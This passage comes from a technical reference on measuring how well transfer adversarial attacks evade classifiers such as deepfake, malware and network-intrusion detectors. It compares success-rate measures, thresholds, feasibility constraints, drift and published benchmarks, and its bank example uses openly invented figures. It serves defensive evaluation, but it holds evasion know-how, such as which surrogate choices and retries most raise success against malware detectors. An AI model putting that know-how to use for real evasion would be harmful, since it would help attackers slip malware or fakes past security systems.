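| Best surrogate (BAA), ViT-B | 32.74% | 67.26% |

"Worst" and "best" are from the attacker's point of view, so the "worst" accuracy, 58.62%, is the highest one and the best case for the defender.

The best accuracy is the closest of the three to a best-single-surrogate rate, but it uses one surrogate for all targets. An attacker with a particular target in mind could choose a better surrogate for it. The comparison of ResNet-50 and ViT-B at the start of this reference, which used the stronger routine combined with SGM, is an example. On the eight targets attacked with both surrogates, average accuracy was 29.9% with ResNet-50 and 28.6% with ViT-B. Choosing the better surrogate for each target would have lowered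 it to 20.3%.

All three measures average over inputs before comparing surrogates, so none of them is a pool worst-case rate. The gap between the best and worst accuracy still shows how much an attack depends on its surrogate.

That gap can be compared between attacks only if they use the same surrogates. Li and colleagues report that PNA, a method for vision transformers, had the best worst-case result, 31.50%. But PNA ran on only four surrogates, all transformers, so its worst case excludes Inception v3. On the same four, the routine without PNA had a worst-case accuracy of 45.24%. PNA therefore improved the worst case by about 14 points, not the 27 points that a comparison with 58.62% suggests.

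Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, take a worst case over targets instead. In their strictest test, an adversarial example succeeds only if it fools all 18 target models, and they found none that did. The test is demanding for an attack, but an attack's failure shouldn't reassure the operator of any single target, because the attack could fool that target and still fail by missing just one of the other 17. Reports should state whether a worst-case figure covers surrogates, targets or attacks, and whose worst case it is.

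### How precise one target's rate is

A success rate based on $n$ inputs has an approximate 95% binomial interval of

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 inputs, this is about ±2.2 percentage points for a rate of 50%, ±1.3 for 10% and ±1.0 for 5%. $n$ should be the number of inputs in $C_t$, not in the original test set. Mamede and colleagues attacked the same 2,000 images throughout, but a detector that caught only 1,400 of them before the attack would have an interval of ±2.6 points at 50%.

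The formula also works for the worst-case rate of a fixed pool, because each input is either a success or a failure. It doesn't work for the source-averaged rate, where each input contributes the share of surrogates that succeeded on it. The standard error of that rate is the standard deviation of these shares divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Treating every cell of the table as a separate observation can make the interval far too narrow. For example, ten identical surrogates tested on 1,000 inputs fill 10,000 cells. At a success rate of 10%, counting these cells as independent gives an interval of ±0.6 points, but the correct interval is ±1.9 points.

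The best-single-surrogate rate is biased upward because the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy measurements. If five surrogates all had a true rate of 10% and their errors were independent, the highest rate measured on 1,000 inputs would average about 11.1%. Choosing the best surrogate on one half of the inputs and measuring its rate on the other half removes this bias.

These intervals all assume that the inputs are independent, but the 2,000 deepfake images came from only 36 manipulation techniques, and an attack that works on one image from a technique may well work on the others. Repeatedly resampling whole techniques instead of single images would give a safer interval. That interval would still apply only to the study's mix, which gave equal weight to four families of manipulation, and a bank's fraudsters might use a very different mix.

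The binomial formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. It is better to ask how high the true success rate $p$ could be without making this result very unlikely. The chance of no successes in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. This upper bound is 3% with 100 inputs and 0.15% with 2,000, and a rate of 0.15% would still let about 15 of 10,000 manipulated photographs through.

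Neither the interval nor the $3/n$ bound covers surrogates that the evaluator never tried. In the malware example at the start of this reference, attacks built on surrogate A succeeded on 5% of 1,000 files (interval roughly 3.6% to 6.4%), while those built on surrogate B succeeded on 40%. Testing more files with surrogate A would only have narrowed the interval around 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement and argue that confidence intervals account only for sampling variation.

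*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise warns against inferring general robustness from resistance to one transfer attack, and shows how large evaluation errors can be. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, was 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 in its original evaluation, but stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to below 10%, a drop too large to plausibly be sampling error.

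The $3/n$ rule isn't reliable for the surrogates themselves, because it assumes a random sample of the models that attackers will use. The evaluator chose the surrogates from what was available, and attackers may use models that don't exist yet. Even if the sample were random, finding no successful attack from 20 surrogates would be weak assurance, since the chance that the next one produces one could still be as high as about 15%.

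## Adapting the evaluation to malware, intrusion and deepfake detectors

Most transfer research uses general image classifiers. For these, one wrong label is usually as bad as another, and any grid of pixel values is a valid image. For security classifiers, some errors are worse than others, and malware and intrusion detectors also have constraints on which inputs are valid.

### Which errors count

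A detector can miss a harmful input or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. An attacker trying to evade detection wants only the miss, so the attack success rate should count only harmful inputs that the detector classifies as harmless.

Averaging misclassification rates over both directions can hide the rate relevant to a particular attack. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the gender classifiers of three commercial vision services. Baidu's classifier mislabelled 11.7% of the altered photographs of men and 6.9% of those of women, while Alibaba's mislabelled 4.9% and 8.2%. Baidu's looks weaker on average, but an attacker who needs a woman's photograph to pass as a man's would succeed more often against Alibaba's.

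False alarms still matter, because a detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, a study of 15 network intrusion detectors, combines both concerns in a Robustness Index:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{BA + F1 - \mathrm{ASR} + 1}{3}$$

$BA$ is the average of the detector's accuracy on harmful traffic and its accuracy on harmless traffic. $F1$ combines precision (the share of a detector's verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases it finds), averaged over the two classes. With Alatawi's mix of test data, a useless detector that flagged everything would still score about 0.58 out of 1 on the index. Readers therefore need to see the index alongside its components, which Alatawi publishes with it.

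Alatawi's success rate also includes attacks that the detector missed before anyone altered them. One of the 15 models caught only 43% of unaltered attacks, so its success rate would be about 57% even if no attack were altered.

### Success at a fixed false-alarm rate

The operating threshold determines how a detector trades misses against false alarms. Suppose the bank's team attacks 1,000 manipulated photographs and records the detector's score for each one before and after the attack. These figures are invented:

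| Score before the attack | Photographs | 0.8 or more after | 0.5 to 0.8 after | Below 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 800 | 480 | 275 | 45 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 5% of authentic photographs. It catches 950 manipulated photographs before the attack, and 95 of those evade it after the attack, a success rate of 10%. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags only 1% of authentic photographs. It catches 800 manipulated ones before the attack, and 320 of those evade it afterwards, a success rate of 40%. The detector, the adversarial examples and their scores are the same in both cases.

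Two detectors are therefore comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. For a chosen rate $\alpha$, the evaluator finds each detector's threshold using unaltered harmless inputs:

$$\tau_\alpha = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\text{harmless inputs scoring } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all harmless inputs}} \le \alpha\right\}$$

These inputs should be separate from the test set, and the threshold should stay fixed once the attack begins. If the operator already uses a particular threshold, the evaluator should test that one and report its false-alarm rate. Adding results at two or three other rates takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator only has to compare the saved scores with new thresholds.

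Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. With 1,000 harmless inputs, a measured rate of 1% is based on ten false alarms and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. An intrusion detector that checks a million connections a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily at 1%, so its operator may need a rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a sample of a million harmless connections would produce only about 100 false alarms.

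Published thresholds may not suit an operator. Mamede and colleagues, for example, chose theirs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A bank whose customers are nearly all honest would probably accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Inputs that still work

A pixel-style budget can allow changes that make no sense in other kinds of data. Records of network connections usually include a protocol number between 0 and 255, where 6 means TCP. If the evaluator scales this number to between 0 and 1 and applies a budget of 8/255, the attack can change 6 to 14, so the record no longer describes a TCP connection. The same budget lets a byte count with a range of one million change by about 31,000, even if the record's packet count makes the new total impossible.

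*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, the numbers a classifier receives, from the problem space, the real programs or traffic. A change to the numbers may not correspond to any working program. Changing the program can also alter features the attacker didn't mean to touch, which the paper calls side-effect features.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware detectors, use its four requirements for a realistic attack:

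- The attacker can make the change in practice.
- The program keeps its original malicious behaviour.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives the preprocessing that comes before classification.

An evaluator can test a malware detector on finished files rather than on feature vectors alone. Suppose a detector normally catches 1,000 malicious files, but misses 400 of them when their feature vectors are altered. The team can build working files for only 250 of those 400. When it extracts the features again from the finished files, the detector catches 70 because of side effects, so 180 still pass. The attack's success rate is 18%, compared with 40% if measured in feature space.

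Alatawi altered the features of network records directly and describes the results as measuring feature-level robustness, with packet-level feasibility left untested. Such results could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do, because some altered records may be impossible, while a real attacker may be able to change certain features by more than a small perturbation budget allows.

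For programs, a list of permitted modifications replaces the perturbation budget, and it can matter just as much. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors to resist an attacker who had half of the modifications in their collection. A white-box attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half and 91.3% of the time with the full collection. Evaluators should therefore give every attack the same list and publish it, along with the number of changes each attack made.

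Deepfake detectors are easier to evaluate in this respect, since an image remains valid when its pixel values change slightly. But the manipulated face must still look convincing, and the file has to survive whatever compression the service applies.

### Surrogates for detectors with different features

Many image models are public, but evaluators of malware and intrusion detectors often have to train their own surrogates. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), surrogates in earlier malware studies usually used the same features as the target but had a smaller training set, a different architecture or both.

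This assumes the attacker knows the target's features. Image classifiers all start from pixels, but one malware detector may examine an app's permissions while another examines the functions it calls. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) proposes scoring how feasible transfer is against an intrusion detector, based on the overlap in features and the similarity of the architectures and training data. For these detectors, the list of compatibility factors should include the feature set.

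McFadden and colleagues measured its effect with seven kinds of classifier, three feature sets and two training years, which gave 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs. They trained surrogates and targets on separate halves of each year's data. For the attacks, they used malware from the year after the target's training data and kept only files that every classifier had detected before the attack. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

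The table compares two attacks. One sends the target a single example prepared on the surrogate, and the other may submit up to 20 versions of each file.

| What differs between surrogate and target | One prepared example | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of training data | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Kind of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
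| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairs | 43.3% | 78.8% |

When the attacker had only one attempt, using the wrong feature set reduced success about as much as being wrong about everything. The attacker still did well in the hardest case, but all the training data came from the same app market, so an outsider who trained on apps from elsewhere might do worse.

The 20-attempt version chooses each change based on the current state of the file and uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop. It therefore fits the retrying attacker, although McFadden and colleagues describe it as a combination of transfer and query attack. Comparing the two columns shows how much extra attempts can add. On average, the 20-attempt version overtook the single prepared example within three attempts.

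The gap was widest for DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. When the surrogate differed in all three ways, one prepared example succeeded 4.2% of the time, but 20 attempts raised the rate to 41.1%.

### Detectors without gradients

Many malware and intrusion detectors use decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Suya and colleagues point out that estimating the target's gradient through queries makes no sense for such models, though other query attacks still work. A gradient attack can't use tree-based models as surrogates either, but the attack by McFadden and colleagues learns by trial and error, so it can use even a random forest.

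Alatawi used such models as targets, generating adversarial examples against a small neural network using eight attacks and then sending them to 14 other detectors, eight of them tree-based. The table shows the share of attack records that some of these detectors caught.

| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Unaltered and altered attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as the surrogate | 92% | 57% |
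| Random forest | 97% | 65% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 97% | 74% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 98% | 87% |
| Another neural network | 91% | 80% |

The random forest lost 32 points, almost as many as the surrogate, while the other neural network lost only 11, so similarity of design predicted vulnerability poorly here. The losses on altered records alone were probably larger, because more than half of the attack records in the second column were unaltered. But all the models were trained on the same data, which helps the attacker. The test also used only one surrogate, so the ranking of targets might not hold for others.

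### Data and detectors that change over time

Malware and harmless software both change, so a detector gradually becomes less accurate, a problem known as drift. In the study by McFadden and colleagues, the detectors' average F1 score was 80.4% in the first month after training but 26.7% over three years. A random split of the data hides drift because it trains the detector on files newer than some of those in the test.

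Evasion also became easier as the detectors aged. The success rate of the 20-attempt attack depended on when the malware appeared:

| Age of the malware relative to the target's training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same year | 70.0% |
| One year later | about 79% |
| Two years later | 89.4% |
| Three years later | 95.4% |

These rates cover only malware that the detectors caught before the attack, so the increase is in addition to the ordinary loss of accuracy. The increase may be because newer malware scores closer to the threshold, where a smaller change is enough to evade detection.

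Labels are another source of uncertainty. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it. When they required four, the average attack success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute this to better surrogates and to a larger test set, since the stricter rule makes malware easier to recognise. Anyone comparing two studies therefore needs to check how each defined malware.

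Updating a detector can undo the protection it gained from adversarial training. Over three years, a black-box attack had an average success rate of 0.4% against detectors that McFadden and colleagues had adversarially trained. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps made the detectors much more accurate on new software, but raised the attack's success rate to 20.6%. Adding new adversarial examples to each update kept the rate at 0.8%. The attack was fixed throughout, so an attacker who adapted it to each update might do better.

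*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that pitfalls in design and evaluation were widespread and could produce unrealistic results. For a transfer evaluation, it makes sense to train the target only on data older than the test inputs, report attack success separately by input age, and repeat the attacks after every update.

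### Deepfake detectors in the DUMB framework

Serrano and colleagues applied the DUMB framework of Alecci and colleagues to five deepfake detectors. They varied the surrogate's architecture and the source of the test images but kept the class balance the same. Three of the detectors work mainly on the image itself, while the other two look for traces in its frequencies or fine noise.

The evaluation used three attacks with a budget of 9/255. FGSM takes one step, PGD was run for four, and FPBA alters both pixels and frequencies. The table shows average success rates against detectors without adversarial training.

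| Surrogate and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Another detector, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Target itself, Celeb-DF-V2 | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Another detector, Celeb-DF-V2 | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On Celeb-DF-V2, all three attacks did slightly better when the images were made using another detector than when they were made using the target. As with the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, this is a warning sign that the white-box attack was too weak or that something else affected the count. The formula divides by all attacked images, so it may include images that the detectors misclassified before the attack. There were probably more of these on Celeb-DF-V2, where the average AUC before the attacks was 79.8%, compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++. Serrano and colleagues give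 no operating threshold or false-alarm rate, so the figures don't show how many fakes would get past a deployed detector.

The study mainly aimed to test adversarial training. The next table averages over the three attacks, with a different detector as the surrogate.

| Adversarial examples used in training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, built on the same architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
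| PGD, built on several architectures | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, same architecture | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

Training on more varied examples helped a great deal on FaceForensics++ but made almost no difference on Celeb-DF-V2. An evaluator who tested only on images like the training data would have greatly overestimated the defence.

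Even the 6.2% is optimistic, because the training and test examples came from the same attacks and surrogate architectures. When Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks from the target's own architecture and tested on the third, attack success on FaceForensics++ was between 38.9% and 39.9%, roughly double the 20.1% they got when training on all three. They didn't run a similar test with held-out surrogates.

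### Laboratory conclusions on commercial services

Mao and colleagues tested whether conclusions from laboratory models held for four commercial services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings and applied each to 200 images per task. For object recognition, the average misclassification rates with ResNet surrogates were 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba.

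The services return many labels, each with a confidence score. Mao and colleagues ignored labels below 50% for Google and Amazon but used a cut-off of 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give low scores to many of their labels. They warn against using the results to rank the services. The percentages are also several years old and are no guide to how the services perform today, but the comparison with laboratory findings is still useful:

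| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held only in part, since 2.9% to 10.0% of examples produced the surrogate's wrong label |
| A larger cap on each pixel's change greatly improves transfer | Held only in part, since the Euclidean size of the change mattered more |
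| Simpler surrogates are better | Did not hold, and medium-depth networks sometimes did best |
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | Did not hold, and no family was best throughout |
| A larger lead in raw scores ($\kappa$) improves transfer | Often did not hold, and the lead in probabilities was a better guide |

The result on simpler surrogates doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues, because the two papers measured complexity differently. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a model's loss varied, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. Mao and colleagues also didn't know which architectures the services used, so their failure to find a best family is compatible with the benefit of sharing the target's architecture.

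Random changes fooled all four targets much more often than the real attacks did on average. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by a tenth of its range, drawing new random patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The misclassification rates were 39.1% for Google, 36.7% for Baidu, 25.4% for Alibaba and 16.5% for Amazon. Much of the apparent transfer at such large budgets may therefore come from general damage to the image, which is why the random-noise control is worth including.

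Newer studies of security classifiers report conflicting results for single-step attacks. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks between malware detectors, which they attribute to overfitting to the surrogate. In the deepfake study by Serrano and colleagues, PGD did much better than FGSM. Perturbation size may explain part of the conflict, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack may use much less. However, Serrano and colleagues chose the number of PGD steps so that the attack would reach its limit.

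## Reporting the evaluation, and what published benchmarks report

In the five-surrogate example, the bank's team could truthfully report a success rate of 16.2%, 40% or 55%. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell which attacker it describes, or whether other surrogates would have changed it. To check the claim, the reader needs the following:

| Item | What a reader can't tell without it |
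|---|---|
| Description of the attacker, and the rule for which surrogates are eligible | Whether a real attacker could have had these surrogates, or whether the evaluator left out the most dangerous ones |
| Each surrogate's architecture, pretraining, training data and exact weights | Whether a low rate came from surrogates that were all unlike the target |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the target's false-alarm rate | How many of the misses the attack caused |
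| Attack settings and amount of computation | Whether a longer or better-tuned attack would have done more damage |
| Transfer matrix, or one rate per surrogate if there is a single target | Whether one surrogate produced nearly all the successes |
| Source-averaged, best-single-surrogate and pool worst-case rates | How much the result depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate and number of attempts |
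| Uncertainty, and what it covers | Whether a gap between two rates could be chance |
| Result for every input and surrogate | How far the successes overlap, and so what an attacker with a few attempts would achieve |

An attack's name does not fully describe it. Mamede and colleagues left out the one part of AutoAttack that doesn't work with two classes, and they aimed both AutoAttack and CW-EOT at each surrogate's operating threshold instead of a score of 0.5. They ran CW-EOT for 100 rounds with ten randomly altered copies per round, which required 1,000 gradient computations per image, or 120 million for 2,000 images and 60 surrogates. Using one copy per round would require a tenth as many computations, but the attack would have the same name.

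Reports should give the attack's success rate against its own surrogate alongside the attack settings. In the deepfake study, AutoAttack fooled its surrogate on 99.78% of images on average, but on only 89.66% for one detector. Knowing this, readers can allow for a slightly weaker attack from that surrogate.

A model's accuracy on unaltered inputs can completely change the interpretation of an attack's success rate. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study of 23 attacks described earlier, gives PGD a success rate of 22.1% against one adversarially trained model and 18.6% against another. Without any attack, the two models misclassify 22.2% and 18.6% of the same images, so PGD left their error rates practically unchanged. Zhao and colleagues chose test images that four undefended networks classify correctly, but the adversarially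 trained models get some of them wrong. Readers can spot the problem only because the same table lists the accuracy figures at the top.

That table also lists a 2.0% success rate for an attack on NRP, a defence that cleans the image before classification. NRP's error rate on unaltered images is 9.8%, so the attacked images were easier to classify than the originals. The 2.0% can't be the share of images on which the attack caused an error.

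The results for individual inputs are the most useful to publish, because readers can calculate all the summaries from them. For the bank, these results would be a table with 1,000 rows and five columns, where each cell records whether a photograph got past the detector. Including the detector's scores is even better, because readers can then try other thresholds. The bank may not want to publish working attacks on its own detector, but it can release the table without the photographs.

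Studies with many targets should also report each target's result separately. In the deepfake study, AutoAttack's worst-case rate in the restricted pool had a mean of 29.71% and a median of 20.32%. A minority of detectors with much higher rates pulled up the mean.

### What existing guidance asks for

The most detailed checklist is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. They ask developers of defences to state a precise threat model, report accuracy without an attack, plot attack success against perturbation budget, list all attack settings, check that the attacks have converged, and release code and trained models. These items cover much of the table above.

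The checklist includes a transfer attack from a substitute model similar to the defended one. This attack is mainly meant to catch faulty white-box tests, and one well-matched surrogate may be enough for that. An operator who wants to know how an outsider would fare needs more, but the checklist doesn't include an eligibility rule, a minimum number of surrogates or separate results for each surrogate.

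The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes transfer from a surrogate model as one way to attack a model without access to its internals. The taxonomy gives evaluators a shared vocabulary for describing the attacker but doesn't set a standard for reporting results, so an evaluator could follow it exactly and still report a single success rate from one unnamed surrogate.

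For comparing attacks, Zhao and colleagues also recommend plotting success against the number of rounds, giving similar attacks equal settings, and using several measures of how visible the changes are. The first two recommendations add detail to the attack settings item. For the third, they computed five image-quality measures and had ten graduate students compare 3,000 pairs of attacked images. Almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD, although the same cap applied to all of them. This matters for the bank if an employee also looks at the photographs.

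Maho and colleagues argue that the success rate alone is not a sound measure and that the size of the change should be central. Their proposal and the budget curve from Carlini and colleagues both address the problem that a success rate at one budget does not show how quickly the target fails as the budget grows.

None of this guidance covers the choice of surrogates in enough detail to make a transfer result checkable.

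### What RobustBench covers

RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, is the closest thing to a standard robustness test, but its score doesn't directly measure robustness to transfer attacks because the test uses no surrogate model. In the standard test, AutoAttack runs directly on the model under evaluation, using its gradients, and the score is the accuracy that remains. One part of AutoAttack uses only the model's outputs, but that part is a query attack on the same model.

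A high RobustBench score is still relevant, because no transfer attack can do more damage than the best possible white-box attack at the same budget. AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured score is only an upper limit on accuracy under that best attack. Even so, a model that scores well probably resists transfer attacks at the same budget. Djilani and colleagues recorded low success rates against defended ImageNet models, which is consistent with this.

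A low RobustBench score is much less informative. An ordinary image classifier typically scores close to 0%, but in TA-Bench, plain I-FGSM examples built on ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary models only about 12% of the time. Stronger attacks fooled them far more often, and the RobustBench score can't distinguish between these cases.

RobustBench limits its standard leaderboard to models that AutoAttack can test reliably. It excludes defences that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These are the defences where a transfer attack is most likely to find a weakness that a white-box attack missed, as with DiffPure, which adds random noise. RobustBench also tests general image classification, so it has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate or a list of permitted changes to a malicious file.

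### Published protocols side by side

The table compares six evaluations on the items that affect the headline figure most.

| Evaluation | Surrogates | Targets | Budget | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50, with three others in some checks | Four undefended models, ten defences and Google Cloud Vision | 16/255, with some tests at 8/255 | Success rate for each attack and target |
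| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | Ten, each in turn | The other nine, plus 15 more in further tests | 8/255, or a Euclidean length of 5 | Targets' accuracy: average, worst and best over surrogates |
| Djilani and colleagues (RobustBlack) | Undefended and defended models | Undefended and defended models | 4/255 | Success rate for each attack and target |
| Brau and colleagues (TransferBench) | Groups of models, different in each scenario | 11 | Set by the scenario | Success rate and average queries per success |
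| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 in the tests described earlier | Seven other standard models in those tests | 16/255 | Success rate for each attack and target |
| Mamede and colleagues | 60, each in turn | The other 59 | 8/255 | Source-averaged rate and two pool worst-case rates |

Two other benchmarks also focus on attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) ranks query and transfer attacks on a leaderboard. SIA came first among untargeted transfer attacks, and Bayesian Attack came first among targeted ones. *Benchmarking transferable adversarial attacks* (2024) introduces TAA-Bench, a common framework for running ten transfer attacks.

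Brau and colleagues report 17 settings for TransferBench in their abstract but 16 on the project's website, where a counter also lists six scenarios. The six match the combinations of two datasets and three types of surrogate pool: the target's own family, other families, and the target's own family with defended targets. Neither source explains why the number of settings differs. Anyone who cites a result from the benchmark should name the scenario and the code version, because the number of settings doesn't identify either.

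TransferBench's second measure, average queries per success, can mislead when it is reported without the success rate. Suppose one attack fools the target on 90 of 100 images with five queries each, while another fools it on only ten easy images with one query each. The second attack looks five times as efficient but fails on 90 images. The website's leaderboard avoids this problem because it has a column for each measure.

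### Data overlap and budgets

Zhao and colleagues use surrogates and targets trained on ImageNet, as do Li and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' one exception is Google Cloud Vision, whose training data and architecture are unknown. They explicitly leave transfer between datasets out of their study, and note that few earlier papers had explored it. The deepfake study varies the overlap between the surrogate's and target's training data, but only in the manipulated images.

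The shared training data is probably the biggest limit on what the image benchmarks can show about a private detector, because the earlier results on partial overlap don't provide a standard way to correct for it.

Budgets range from 4/255 to 16/255 across the six evaluations, so their success rates aren't comparable. Even the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. These are success rates from the tests by Zhao and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target:

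| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DI (random resizing) | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| CDA (trained generator) | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 22.7% | 77.7% |

DI and CDA look equally good at 16/255, but DI succeeds twice as often as CDA at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues write that their findings hold at the smaller budget. This is true of the comparison between DI and similar attacks, but the generators' lead over other categories mostly disappears. RFA loses most of its power at 8/255 because its surrogate was trained to resist changes of up to that size. An evaluator who chooses the strongest attack from a table of results at 16/255 could easily choose the wrong one for testing a detector at 8/255.

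The budget also matters when comparing new attack results with a defence's own published results. PubDef, a classifier trained against transferred examples from 24 public models, was designed for a budget of 4/255. Zhao and colleagues attacked it at 16/255 and warn that their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Without that warning, a reader could think PGD's 48.7% success rate at 16/255 refutes the defence.

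### Uncertainty and released material

Zhao and colleagues report that none of the papers that introduced the 23 attacks they tested included statistical analysis. They repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no random choices, and the standard deviations for the other seven were at most 1.3 percentage points.

These repeats measure only the randomness inside the attacks. For a deterministic attack, they would give a standard deviation of zero even with only ten images. With 1,000 images and a success rate of 50%, the choice of images alone gives an interval of about ±3 points, and the choice of surrogate can change the result far more. The jackknife in the deepfake study is more informative because it estimates how much the result depends on which detectors were in the pool.

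The size of the test set also belongs in a report, as the Google Cloud Vision results show. To limit costs, Zhao and colleagues sent only 100 images per attack. The five attacks that alter the input had success rates between 61% and 67%, with Admix highest, although DI had beaten Admix on all four undefended models. Each of these rates has a confidence interval of more than ±9 points, so the results can't be used to rank the five attacks. The gap between PGD at 55% and the best generator at 94% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

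Li and colleagues released their code and the filenames of their 5,000 test images, so anyone can run a new attack on the same inputs. They reported the targets' accuracy instead of the attack success rate to make it easier to add new targets without changing the set of images.

Mamede and colleagues released 240,000 adversarial images, the complete transfer results, the detector configurations and the evaluation code. The images save other evaluators the computation needed to attack 60 surrogates. The bank's team could run them and the 2,000 originals through its own detector and compute all three summaries without building any attacks. It would still have to apply its own eligibility rule to the 60 surrogates, and the test would cover only the manipulation techniques used in those images.

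Developers can also train their detectors on public adversarial images, so the report should say whether the target's training data included them.

The list of released material doesn't mention the trained detectors. Researchers could retrain them from the configuration files, which record the random seed, but differences in hardware and software may produce slightly different models. Researchers would need the original weights to test a new attack on exactly the same targets.

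### Ranking attacks and assessing a target

Most of these evaluations are designed to compare attacks. They run many attacks from the same surrogates against the same targets at the same budget, report success rates and share code. Few vary the training data, compute a worst case for each input or estimate how much the result depends on the pool of models.

These omissions do less harm in a comparison of attacks than they would in an assessment of one detector. Suppose that sharing ImageNet with the target raises every attack's success rate by ten points. The ranking stays the same, so a researcher can still identify the best attack. But an operator whose training data are private would overestimate the attacks' success rates by ten points. In practice the effect probably differs between attacks, as it did in the deepfake study, so even the ranking may not hold for attackers with other data.

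The two purposes also require reading the results differently. Zhao and colleagues publish a table with a row for each attack and a column for each target. Someone choosing an attack compares the rows to find one that does well against almost every target. GAPF, a trained generator, is one example, with the highest success rate against both PubDef (99.3%) and Google Cloud Vision (94.0%). The operator of a system protected by NRP needs only the NRP column, where GAPF succeeds 14.3% of the time and PI, a variant of the momentum attack, 93.3%. An operator who tested only with GAPF would badly underestimate the system's weakness.

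Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because NRP was trained to remove broad, smooth patterns like those that generators produce, and works poorly against fine-grained noise, while DiffPure works poorly against the smooth patterns. An average over targets hides both weaknesses because it combines results for defences that are weak against different kinds of perturbation.

An evaluator can still use attack benchmarks to choose which attacks to run. Taking the best attack from each category makes sense, since attacks that work in different ways are more likely to expose different weaknesses. The report on the bank's detector should not include the benchmark's success rates, because they were measured on other targets and usually with a different attacker.

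The opposite mistake is to treat an assessment of a target as a ranking of attacks. The deepfake study doesn't show that CW-EOT is the best attack on deepfake detectors. CW-EOT had a higher average success rate than AutoAttack, but the study compared only these two, and AutoAttack was not designed for transfer.

### A short model report

The report below continues the five-surrogate example, and all its figures are invented. The bank fine-tuned its detector from a public ViT-B model pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives each surrogate's AUC on unaltered images.

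| Surrogate | Backbone and pretraining | Training data | AUC | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViT-B, the same public weights as the target | FaceForensics++ | 93% | 40% |
| 2 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | FaceForensics++ | 91% | 15% |
| 3 | Swin-T, ImageNet | FaceForensics++ | 92% | 12% |
| 4 | ResNet-50, face recognition | Celeb-DF-V2 | 79% | 5% |
| 5 | ViT-B, ImageNet, adversarially trained | FaceForensics++ | 85% | 9% |

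The rest fits into a second table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with public models and data, who has five attempts per photograph and sees only pass or fail |
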